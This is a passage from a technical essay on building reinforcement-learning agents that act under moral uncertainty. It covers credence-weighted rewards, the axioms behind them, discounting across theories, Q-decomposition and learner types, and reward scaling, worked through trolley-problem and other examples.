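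*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2020) closes this gap with a second ranking. The first ranking covers the options of a person with particular credences, and the second covers hypothetical prospects that fix the probabilities of the theories as well as of the outcomes. To give such probabilities a clear sense, Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory of value with a quantum device. Both rankings must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the hypothetical one must also respect unanimity. A further condition, the Consistency Axiom, ensures that any difference between the rankings comes from the probabilities and not from the values. A theorem of Karni and Schmeidler then implies that exactly one set of probabilities p_i fits the rankings, and that one option is better than another exactly when it has a higher expected value of Σ p_i G_i,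 where G_i is theory i's value function.

Squared credences fail this stricter test because independence now applies to gambles over theories. Doing nothing in the trolley problem is a gamble of this kind, with a 30% chance of −5 and a 70% chance of 0. Its value has to be 30% of the way from 0 to −5, which is −1.5, but squaring the 30% credence gives 0.09 × −5 = −0.45.

In return, the agent has to be able to compare an outcome under one theory with an outcome under another. Riedener defines a difference on one theory as twice as large as a difference on another if it counts for twice as much in the combined ranking, once the probabilities are separated out. This definition works for someone who already has a combined ranking, but a designer who has to build one from the separate theories can't get the units this way.

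Riedener's agent has to rank some peculiar prospects, such as one in which an animal suffers only if a particular theory is true. Riedener answers that a demon could build a button that worked like this, so the idea is at least coherent.

The axioms also count against rival rules. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, who divides her credence among three theories:

| Option | Theory 1 (33%) | Theory 2 (33%) | Theory 3 (34%) | Weighted sum |
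|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.32 |
| A′ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

If she settles each choice between two options by a credence-weighted vote, she swaps A for B, B for C and C for A′. Every theory rates A′ one point below A, so she is certain that the trades have left her worse off. I have added the weighted sum to their table, and an agent that maximizes it keeps A.

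Of these axioms, I think a moral philosopher is most likely to reject completeness and independence. Completeness excludes values that nobody can compare, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can't express a goal with incomparable or incommensurable parts.

Independence conflicts with some limits on what an agent may do. Suppose an agent must produce as much welfare as it can while keeping the expected number of rights violations to 0.5 or less. It chooses 1 unit of welfare with no violations over 10 units with one violation. If a coin flip instead determines whether its choice takes effect or nothing happens, the expected results are 0.5 units with no violations and 5 units with 0.5 violations. Both are within the limit, so the agent now prefers the option with more welfare.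 Bowling and colleagues find the same sort of reversal in constrained decision processes, where an agent maximizes one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

Defenders of independence can reply that if the coin lets the choice take effect, the agent is back in the original situation and will wish it had chosen differently. A believer in rights might reject a limit on the expected number of violations and say that no amount of welfare makes up for even a small chance of a violation, but that view violates continuity instead.

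### Caution across theories

In another invented case, an agent has equal credence in two theories. A bold option scores 100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, and a safe option scores 45 on both. The rule favours the bold option by 50 to 45, but it doesn't seem unreasonable to prefer the safe one. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this preference. It takes the value of the worst result and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), a function of the improvement's probability p, rather than by p itself. If r(p) = p², the bold option is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 and the safe option is still worth 45.

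MacAskill and Ord hold that we should be cautious in this way about morality if and only if we should be cautious about facts, and they assume neutrality to keep their exposition simple. The analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore doesn't settle whether we should be cautious or neutral. Riedener's theorem settles it in favour of neutrality, but only for those who accept independence, the axiom that Buchak's theory drops.

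A good reason for caution, apart from temperament, is that luck won't even out over many of these gambles, because the same moral theory is true every time. A common defence of risk neutrality about money, that luck evens out, therefore doesn't apply here. An agent that makes the bold choice 1,000 times ends up with either 100,000 or nothing, while an agent that makes the safe choice each time is certain to get 45,000. Lasting uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug works, has the same effect, so this isn't a reason to treat morality differently. The point matters more for a trained policy than for a person, since many machines may run the same policy.

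But caution can also cause trouble. Suppose we add a second bold option that scores 0 on theory 1 and 100 on theory 2. If the agent is cautious about theories but neutral about the risk in coin flips, it values each bold option at 25. A coin flip between them has an expected score of 50 on both theories, so the agent values the flip at 50 and prefers it even to the safe option. Once the coin lands, the agent has a bold option that it values at only 25, so it would rather flip again.

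An agent that is equally cautious about coin flips doesn't have this problem. The flip gives it 100 in two of four equally likely cases and 0 in the other two, so the agent values the flip at 25, the same as either bold option. This supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, whichever attitude to risk is correct.

Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues that nobody can plausibly take both kinds into account at once. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument needs a principle, "Standard Dominance", that shouldn't appeal to anyone who is really unsure how risk-averse morality requires us to be.

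A theory's own attitude to risky outcomes is a separate matter and belongs inside W_i. If a designer assigns −X to outcomes in which X people are harmed, the theory becomes indifferent between certain harm to one person and a 20% chance of harm to five. For a theory on which gambling with lives is wrong, the designer needs to assign different values.

Caution also has a practical drawback for a learning agent, which may need a larger state than a neutral agent would. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, with no variance. When the penalty per unit of variance is greater than 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow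 it only if its state records the first reward.

### Adding up over time

According to the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives step by step. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and a designer could always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

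Markovian rewards require a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and a step t that would come before either of them. The advantage of A over B when t comes first has to be γ(t) times the advantage of A over B alone, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Preferences obey all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

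for every step t and every history h that follows it, with a utility of zero for the empty history.

Some sensible goals fail this test. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that no Markovian reward can express certain tasks. Bowling and colleagues discuss one with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. A nurse who ought to take turns between two patients is in a similar position. After she has helped Ann, it is better to help Ben, and vice versa. The earlier step reverses her preference about the later one, and no discount between 0 and 1 can do that. The problem goes away if the state records whom she helped last.

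The sum of the moral theories may fail the test even if every theory passes it, because the theories may discount the future at different rates. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of a government that knows all the effects of a carbon tax but not how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now.

Suppose an agent with equal credence in two theories can have one of two prizes, both the same number of steps away. Theory 1 has a γ of 1 and values its prize at 1. Theory 2 has a γ of 0.9 and values its own prize at 2. Neither gives any value to the other's prize. The agent adds up the discounted values, each multiplied by 0.5:

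| Steps to go | Theory 1's prize | Theory 2's prize | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Theory 1's |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Theory 1's |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Theory 2's |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Theory 2's |

The agent sets out for one prize and switches to another on the way, although it has learned nothing new about ethics or the prizes. If changing course takes resources, the agent uses some on a plan that it will abandon and more on the switch.

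The outcome can be worse when the choice repeats. In an example by Pitis, an agent chooses to work or play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted with a γ of 0.5, and work gives 0.3, discounted with a γ of 0.9. Judged from the start, playing for ever is worth 1.00, working for ever 3.00, and playing once before working for ever 3.20. So the agent plays at the first step and plans to work from the second. At the second step it faces the same choice and plays again, and it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the three plans.

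Pitis proved that the difficulty is general. The proof adds *dynamic consistency* to the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, meaning that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choice match the ones it will have tomorrow. Theory i's value for the next state has a weight today of w_i γ_i if we discount within each theory and then add up, or w_i γ if we add up first and then apply the combined discount γ. These weights have to be equal for every theory whose w_i isn't zero, so each of those theories must have γ_i = γ. If their discounts differ, no single Markovian reward can represent the combination consistently.

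Pitis proposes solving this by letting the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each theory's weight by γ_i/γ, which requires only one extra number per theory in the state. In the prize example, with a combined γ of 1, theory 2's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.17 over the ten steps. Its prize is therefore worth 0.35 on arrival, the same as at the start, so the agent keeps to its plan.

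But these weights are no longer credences. On arrival, theory 1 has 74% of the total weight, although the agent still thinks the two theories equally likely. After 50 steps, theory 2 would have about 0.5%. An agent that is consistent in this way gradually shifts its weight to its most patient theory. Pitis also describes a compromise, "historical discounting", which mixes some of the original weights back in at every step. The impatient theory then keeps some influence, but the agent is no longer strictly consistent.

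If all the theories have the same discount factor, a single Markovian reward is enough. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments meet this condition because they set γ to 1 throughout. In a long task, a designer who imposes one discount factor on every theory may contradict some of them about how much the future matters.

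## Value functions and temporal difference learning under the rule

An agent trained on the credence-weighted reward R still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as long as the state includes everything that any theory's reward depends on. A learning algorithm therefore needs no changes to handle a reward that combines several moral theories.

The standard results about such processes therefore hold for R. If there are finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1 or every task is sure to end, at least one policy is best from every starting state, and it never needs to choose at random. Its Q-values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

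Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q-values by temporal difference learning. After each step, they compare the old estimate of Q(s, a) with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next action. The gap between the target and the old estimate is the *temporal difference error*, and the algorithm moves the estimate toward the target by a fraction α of that gap. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent does take. Sarsa therefore learns the values of the agent's own policy, including any random moves it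 makes to explore.

If the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, Q-learning converges to Q* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, α shrinks at a suitable rate and the rewards are bounded. The weighting keeps the rewards bounded because R is a weighted average of the W_i, so if every theory's numbers lie between −100 and 100, R does too, however many theories there are. Sarsa converges to the same values if the agent also gradually stops exploring. Both guarantees require fixed weights, and the credences here are fixed. In variance voting, the weights change with the policy, and Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which their algorithm for it switches between two actions forever. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, whatever the reward.

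### Adding up the theories' values

The calculation for the insulin case relied on the equation Q = Σ C_i Q_i, which holds for any fixed policy π if all the theories share a discount factor. The proof takes two lines:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_i C_i W_i(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)]

= Σ_i C_i E[Σ_t γ^t W_i(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)] = Σ_i C_i Q_i(s, a)

The first line substitutes the definition of R, and the second moves the sum over theories and the credences outside the average. The policy has to be the same for all the theories because every term must average over the same possible futures. The proof doesn't depend on ethics, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives it for any reward that is a weighted sum of components, such as a simulated spacecraft's reward for landing and its penalty for using fuel.

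The temporal difference error splits in the same way. Suppose one learner trains on R, and a separate learner for each theory trains on W_i alone. They all watch the same agent, and their estimates start out consistent, so that Q = Σ C_i Q_i. If they all use the same next action a′, the error δ of the learner on R is

δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

= Σ_i C_i [W_i + γQ_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)] = Σ_i C_i δ_i

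With tables and a common step size α, the new estimate Q + αδ equals Σ C_i (Q_i + αδ_i), so the estimates remain consistent after this and every later update. One Sarsa learner on the summed reward and a group of Sarsa learners, one per theory, will therefore behave identically if they face the same random events. With neural networks the match is not exact, because when a network corrects its estimate for one state, its estimates for other states also change, by amounts that depend on its own weights.

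Designers already use the split in robotics. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one network with a separate output for each component of the reward, and each output has its own temporal difference error. The method adds up discounted errors over several steps to estimate how much better an action was than expected. Because this estimate is a sum of errors, it also splits by component.

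Errors in the separate values can cancel. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.7 in deontology, and on some step the utilitarian error is +7 and the deontological error is −3. The weighted error is 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0, so a single learner would make no correction, although both predictions were wrong. The cancellation does not affect the choice between actions at that moment, which depends only on the total, but it matters to anyone who wants to explain the total.

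### Why the best cases don't add up

The sum works for a fixed policy, but not if each theory gets to assume its own favourite policy. Let Q_i* be the highest Q-value on theory i that any policy could reach. Then

max over π of Σ_i C_i Q_i(s, a) ≤ Σ_i C_i Q_i*(s, a)

The left-hand side uses a single policy for all the theories. That policy can't score higher on theory i than Q_i*, and since no credence is negative, its weighted total can't exceed the total on the right. The two sides are equal only if one policy is the best for every theory in which the agent has some credence. Otherwise, the right-hand side overestimates the left, and the difference measures the weighted value lost by using one policy for all the theories.

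In Ecoffet and Lehman's guard trolley problem, for example, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can stop the trolley by pushing the large man onto the track. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism, but under deontology it counts against the agent, though much less than pushing does. Lying and then not pushing is pointless, since the trolley hits as many people as if the agent had done nothing.

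To work through the case with illustrative numbers, let lying cost deontology 0.5 and pushing cost it 4. Utilitarianism loses 1 if the man is pushed and X otherwise, where X is the number of people on the track. With X = 5, a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and no discounting, the three courses of action score as follows:

| Course of action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Credence-weighted total |
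|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Lie, then push | −1 | −4.5 | −3.45 |
| Lie, then refrain | −5 | −0.5 | −1.85 |

The agent should do nothing. After the lie, the best possible value is −1 for utilitarianism, if the agent pushes the man, and −0.5 for deontology, if it refrains. The weighted sum of these values is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.65, which looks much better than doing nothing. But no policy can achieve this sum, because the agent would have to both push the man and not push him. The most it can get after lying is −1.85.

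### Q-decomposition and the illusion of control

The choice of learning algorithm matters for any design that trains a separate learner for each theory. Russell and Zimdars showed this for Q-decomposition, their design in which an arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values. The arbitrator ends up with a policy that is optimal for the summed reward if every subagent uses Sarsa, but generally not if every subagent uses Q-learning.

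*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) explains that this happens because the separate learners don't control what the agent does. A Q-learner's target includes its highest Q-value at the next state, as if the learner were going to choose the next action. This is harmless when an agent has only one learner, because that learner does choose the action. When several learners share an agent, each one learns what would happen if it were in charge from the next step on. Researchers call this the *illusion of control*.

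In the guard trolley problem, the separate Q-learners give lying values of −1 and −0.5. Their weighted sum is −0.65, which is better than the −1.50 for doing nothing, so the agent lies to the guard. Pushing is then worth 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−4) = −3.10 and refraining is worth −1.50, so the agent refrains. It ends up with −1.85, having told a lie that helped nobody. More training wouldn't fix this, because each Q-learner has already converged to values that assume the agent will follow that theory's best policy, and the agent follows a different one.

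Sarsa learners that started from the same mistaken values would correct them. If the agent lies and then refrains, the utilitarian error for the lie is −5 − (−1) = −4, and the deontological error is −0.5 + 0 − (−0.5) = 0. The weighted error is −1.2, the amount by which the arbitrator had overvalued lying. With a step size of 0.5, the combined value of lying falls from −0.65 to −1.25 after one such episode and to −1.55 after two. Doing nothing, at −1.50, is then better. The agent lies again only when it explores, and these lies bring the estimate closer to its true value of −1.85.

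Exploration affects the values a little. If the agent kept choosing at random 10% of the time, it would push the man after 5% of its lies, and the Sarsa value of lying would settle at −1.93. In a close case, an error of this size could change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore reduced the share of random actions from 10% to zero during training.

However, the target doesn't have to use the agent's actual next action. The learners can all use the action with the highest *combined* value in the next state, even if the agent took a different one to explore. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an update of this kind as Sarsa-like. With this update, the learners' values are all based on the same future actions, and the agent's random moves aren't built into them.

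The Q-learners make this mistake across a wide range of credences. With five people on the track, they lie whenever the credence in utilitarianism is above 1/9 but push only when it is above 1/2, so between those values they lie and then refrain from pushing. Between 0.50 and about 0.53 they lie and push, although doing nothing would score slightly higher. If X varies from 1 to 10 and the credence from 0 to 1, they lie and then refrain in about 36% of all combinations, based on these illustrative numbers.

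Ecoffet and Lehman found the same pattern when they trained agents on the guard trolley problem. When each theory's values came from Q-learning, the agent often lied to the guard and then left the man alone. When they replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, this happened only rarely, and they attribute the remaining cases to small instabilities in training. Near the boundary between doing nothing and pushing, the totals are so close that a slight error in the values can produce a pointless lie. With Sarsa, the boundary kept oscillating around its equilibrium, and they suggest that lowering the learning rate towards the end of training might settle it.

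The agents in this experiment used variance voting, not the plain credence-weighted sum, but that probably makes little difference to the lesson. Once its weights have settled, variance voting is also a weighted sum of Q-values, with different weights. The arithmetic above shows that the plain sum has the same problem.

The illusion of control can also stop an agent from acting at all. In a hypothetical case, a rescue boat can make one trip, to either a northern or a southern island. One theory assigns a reward of 10 to a trip north and 0 to a trip south, and another does the reverse. With equal credences, either trip is worth 5. But if the discount factor γ is 0.9, the Q-learner for each theory calculates the value of waiting one step as 9, as if the boat will then go to the island that theory favours. The credence-weighted value of waiting is therefore also 9, so the boat waits forever.

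Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this an *attractor*. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but point out that ties are not the cause. If the trip south were worth only 8 to the second theory, waiting would still be worth 8.1, against 5 and 4 for the two trips. Adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't solve the problem.

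Lowering the discount factor γ can remove attractors, the states where the agent prefers to wait. With two prizes of 10, the boat stops preferring to wait once γ is 0.5 or less. More generally, Laroche and colleagues prove that a task without chance or negative rewards, in which the agent can undo every move, has no attractors if γ is at most 1 divided by one less than the number of actions. For an agent that can move in four directions, the guarantee requires a γ of at most 1/3, so a reward three steps away counts for at most 1/27 of its full value. That may be acceptable in a video game, but the designer of a moral agent shouldn't discount the future so heavily just to compensate for a flaw in the learning method. The result also doesn't cover the trolley problems, since their rewards are negative.

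Summed Q-learning values can still be a useful starting point. In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) describe them as an approximation that takes little computation but is not guaranteed to be optimal. They first solved simple subproblems, such as avoiding a single pedestrian, and added up the values. Then they trained a neural network to learn only the difference between this sum and the true value of the whole problem. In one task with several pedestrians and another with several fishing boats, the corrected values did better than both the plain sum and a policy that had learned the whole task without decomposition.

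A designer could use the same method to combine an agent trained only on utilitarianism with one trained only on deontology. In the guard trolley example, the correction for lying would be −1.2. This correction would have to change with the credences, and would be zero if the agent were certain of either theory.

### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic learners

Laroche and colleagues classify multi-learner designs by what each learner assumes about later choices. *Egocentric* learners assume they will make those choices themselves, as separate Q-learners do. *Agnostic* learners assume the agent will choose at random. *Empathic* learners use the choices the agent will actually make, which are those with the highest combined value.

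The differences appear in the value of lying to the guard when X is 5. At a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, doing nothing has a value of −1.50 and is the best choice. At 0.54, doing nothing has a value of −2.70, and lying and pushing is slightly better.

| Learners | Value of lying at 0.3 | First choice at 0.3 | Value of lying at 0.54 | First choice at 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | −0.65 | Lie | −0.77 | Lie |
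| Agnostic | −2.65 | Do nothing | −2.77 | Do nothing |
| Empathic | −1.85 | Do nothing | −2.61 | Lie |

The egocentric learners get the second case right only because they overestimate the value of lying in every case. The agnostic learners get it wrong because they assume that after lying, the agent will fail to push half the time. Laroche and colleagues describe the same weakness in dangerous places such as a bridge, which an agnostic agent would avoid because somebody walking at random would probably fall off. Agnostic learners all make the same assumption about the future, so their values add up correctly and they don't create attractors. But these are the values of a random policy, and the action with the highest value can be far from the best overall.

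Empathic learners find the optimal policy if they all observe the full state. The proof is short. Let a* be the action with the highest combined value in the next state. All the learners use a* in their targets, so the weighted sum of those targets is

Σ_i C_i [W_i + γQ_i(s′, a*)] = R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the target in the Bellman optimality equation for R, and that equation has only one solution. Empathic learners with correct values therefore choose exactly as a single Q-learner trained on the summed reward would.

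The condition about the full state matters because smaller states are one of the main attractions of separate learners. Simpkins and Isbell give the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to distinguish 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. If one learner handles the food and another handles the wolf, each can ignore the other object and needs to distinguish only 25² = 625 arrangements. But a learner that can't see the wolf can't predict when the rabbit will run away, and Laroche and colleagues' proof no longer applies.

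This saving is smaller for moral theories than one might expect. In the guard trolley problem, the deontological theory's reward doesn't depend on how many people are on the track. Its learner still needs that number as an input, because it determines whether the agent will push the man after lying, and so whether lying is likely to lead to a total penalty of 0.5 or 4.5. If the credences vary between episodes, the learner needs them too, for the same reason.

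Laroche and colleagues tested the three assumptions in a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player collects fruit in a maze, receiving a reward of 1 for each piece and −10 whenever one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. The game has about 10²⁸ states, but they used a separate learner for each of the 75 places where fruit could appear, and gave each learner only the information relevant to its place.

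With γ at 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played nearly perfectly. The agnostic agent avoided ghosts so strongly that it rarely finished the fruit. The empathic agent, with γ at 0.9, learned a nearly optimal policy, although its learners didn't see the full state. It also handled random noise in the rewards much better, outperforming the egocentric agent even when the noise had 100 times the variance. The egocentric agent's low discount factor made the value of distant fruit too small to detect.

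The experiment confirms that attractors occur in practice. It is less informative about how well empathic learners would handle moral theories, because the player can usually collect fruit in one place and then in another, whereas the agent in the guard trolley problem can't satisfy one theory now and the other later.

### One learner or one for each theory

A designer who wants to maximize expected choiceworthiness can therefore train either a single learner on R, with Q-learning or Sarsa, or a separate learner for each theory, as long as all of them evaluate the agent's actual policy. With exact values, the two designs lead to the same behavior, so the choice depends on which values the designer wants to see and how well each design learns.

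As in the insulin case, separate values for each theory show which theory a decision depends on, which is why *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses them to explain agents' choices. In the guard trolley example, a single Sarsa learner gives a value of −1.85 for lying and −1.50 for doing nothing. Separate learners show that the utilitarian value is −5 for both, so the whole difference comes from the deontological penalty for lying.

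This example also shows that the theory with the largest numbers doesn't necessarily determine the agent's choice. Utilitarianism accounts for most of both totals but has no effect on which action the agent chooses. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's *influence* by how much the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were removed. A component can have a high value and almost no influence if the agent will receive that value whatever it does.

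Separate values can also help find faults. In one of MacGlashan and colleagues' tests, an agent had learned to land a simulated spacecraft, but its predictions went flat at the end of each flight. This was correct for most reward components but not for the landing reward, because the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving it, and the agent's observations didn't show how long the simulator had been waiting. When the researchers added this information to the state, the predictions improved markedly. Bad predictions for only one theory might similarly reveal that a moral agent's state lacks, for example, a record of its promises.

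These explanations are misleading if the assumption behind the values is false. With egocentric learners, the explanation in the guard trolley problem would be that lying is worth −1 under utilitarianism because it leads to the man being pushed. Someone reading this would conclude that the agent lies in order to save five people, when it is actually about to leave them on the track.

Because the credences stay outside the separate Q-values, a designer can also change them and add up the values again without new training. The result shows how well the *current* policy would score with the new credences, but not which policy would then be best, a limitation that MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the credence in utilitarianism rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With the old Q-values, lying scores 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −3.20 and doing nothing scores −3.00, so the agent still does nothing.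 But the old Q-values are for a policy in which the agent doesn't push after lying. With the new credences it should lie and then push, which scores −2.40, but it can't discover this until it updates its Q-values. Networks that take the credences as an input can avoid this problem by learning in advance how the policy changes with them.

Learning a separate value for each component requires more predictions than learning a single total. When MacGlashan and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm to learn separate values, the simplest version did significantly worse than the original on a set of eight simulated control tasks. The standard algorithm estimates each value with two networks and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. Doing this separately for each component made the total too low, so they had to take all the components from whichever network had the lower total.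 They also had to add a method that reduces conflicts between the components' updates to a shared network. With both changes, separate values did slightly better than the original algorithm overall, though the results varied more.

Recent results don't clearly favor either design. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to push a block to a goal without touching an obstacle, and varied the weight on the safety penalty from 0.1 to 10. At low weights, a learner on the summed reward and separate learners did equally well. At weights of 5 and above, the learner on the sum almost never succeeded, while separate learners did only moderately worse at 5 and still made progress at 10. The researchers suspect this is because a large penalty dominates the learning target of a learner on the sum, whereas a separate learner's target doesn't depend on the weight.

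Credences never exceed 1, but the same thing could happen if one theory's numbers were much larger than another's. Saxena and colleagues also found that adding up the rewards for the stages of a long task before training led to much slower learning, and to failure on the hardest tasks. Their method also changes its weights from state to state and limits how large its targets can become, which may explain part of the difference. They note that the equality between summed rewards and summed values doesn't strictly apply to their method.

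By contrast, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, started from an algorithm that learns a separate value for each objective and replaced those values with a single prediction of the weighted return, since only the weighted value affects the agent's choices. The new version did substantially better across seven simulated control tasks. The researchers also changed the network design, so the improvement isn't evidence that a single prediction is better in itself, but it does show that one can work very well.

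Their agent predicts the whole probability distribution of the return, not only its average, which gives a single learner an advantage over separate learners for each theory. Suppose two theories with equal credence each give an action a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 10. The weighted return is either 0 or 10 if the theories always agree, but it is always 5 if one gives 10 exactly when the other gives 0. The average is 5 in both cases. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about risk needs to know which case it is, and can't tell from separate distributions for the two theories.

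An agent that maximizes the average can combine the two designs. A single learner on R chooses every action, while a separate Sarsa learner for each theory trains on the same experience, only to estimate the policy's value under that theory. If the credence-weighted sum of these estimates diverges from the main learner's values, at least one of the networks is wrong.

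## Putting theories on a common scale

The credence-weighted reward adds one theory's numbers to another's, although each theory's zero and unit are arbitrary. If W represents a theory's preferences, including its preferences between gambles, then so does

W′ = aW + b

for any positive a and any b. This change is called a *positive affine transformation*. The expected value of W′ is a times the expected value of W, plus b, so whichever gamble was better before is still better afterwards.

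If a designer transforms each theory separately, the score of an option becomes

Σ C_i (a_i W_i + b_i) = Σ (C_i a_i) W_i + a constant

The constant is the same for every option, so it can't affect a choice between whole options, though it can affect choices made over several steps, as in the hospital robot example. The multiplier a_i matters more because changing it has the same effect as changing the credence. If an agent has equal credence in two theories and multiplies the second theory's numbers by 10, it behaves exactly like an agent with a credence of 10/11 (about 0.91) in the second theory.

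### Boosted deontology

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this with the classic trolley problem. They trained one agent with their usual deontological theory and another with a "boosted" version, which assigns −10 instead of −1 to throwing the switch but expresses the same preferences.

Let deontology give −k to throwing the switch, with credence p in utilitarianism and X people on the main track. Throwing the switch then scores −p − k(1 − p) and doing nothing scores −pX, so the agent throws the switch when

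p > k / (X − 1 + k)

| People on the main track | Credence needed, usual deontology (k = 1) | Credence needed, boosted deontology (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

For X between 1 and 10, the agent should throw the switch on 74% of the map with the usual numbers, but on only 29% with the boosted ones. A designer can put the threshold for five people anywhere between 0 and 1 by choosing k, and k = 4 puts it at 0.5. The shift follows from the formula, so it hardly matters here that each agent was trained only once.

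Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that there is no fact of the matter about which version of deontology should be added to utilitarianism, because neither theory includes a rate for converting between people harmed and harm caused by the agent.

### How often a theory pays out

In a sequence of decisions, the scale also depends on how often each theory gives a reward. Suppose a care robot has equal credence in two theories. The utilitarian theory gives 0.1 for every step in which a patient is comfortable, and the deontological theory gives −5 for lying to the patient. A lie now would keep the patient comfortable for 100 steps.

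The penalty is fifty times as large as the reward for a comfortable step, so someone reading the two reward functions might expect the robot to be honest. But the comfort adds up to 10 without discounting. With γ at 0.99 it comes to

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 6.3

and the robot lies in both cases. It tells the truth only if γ is below about 0.984.

The length of a step matters too. If engineers make the robot decide twice as often and leave the reward at 0.1 per step, the same period of comfort is worth 20 instead of 10, while the penalty for the single lie stays at 5. This doubles the weight of the theory that rewards comfort. The engineers can avoid this by setting such rewards per hour and multiplying them by the length of the step in hours.

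A designer comparing the scales of two theories therefore has to compare returns, not single rewards. Dividing each theory's rewards by its largest single reward would make things worse here. A comfortable step would be worth 1 and a lie −1, so 100 comfortable steps would outweigh the lie by 100 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

### Clipping and adaptive normalization

Neural networks learn more easily when the numbers they predict are of moderate size, so engineers often rescale rewards for reasons unrelated to ethics. DQN, an early program that learned to play many Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring up to 1,600 points, and DQN counted it as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent trained this way usually maximizes how often it gets rewards instead of their sum,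 which can produce qualitatively different behavior. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that clipping can still work well where the frequency of rewards is a good proxy for the true objective.

Clipping is a very bad proxy in the trolley problem because it makes the agent ignore how many people the trolley would hit, though no one chose this. If a designer clips each theory's reward before weighting it, both choices get −1 under utilitarianism, whether the trolley would hit five people or five million. Doing nothing still gets a higher reward under deontology, so an agent with any credence in deontology never throws the switch. Clipping the weighted sum instead doesn't help. Throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing can't score less, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the switch.

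Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a gentler method, Pop-Art. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets, and trains the network to predict a normalized value g. The unnormalized value is σg + μ. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the unnormalized values stay the same.

For a single learner trained on the summed reward, this does not change the moral trade-off. With a separate learner for each theory, the result depends on which values the designer adds up. Adding the ordinary values gives the credence-weighted sum, but adding the normalized values means dividing each theory's numbers by its own σ, which depends on what the agent has experienced. Suppose a theory's targets have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then one disaster produces a target of −1,000. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001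 in the running estimates, σ jumps to about 10. The theory's everyday judgements then count for a tenth of what they did before, and the effect takes tens of thousands of steps to fade.

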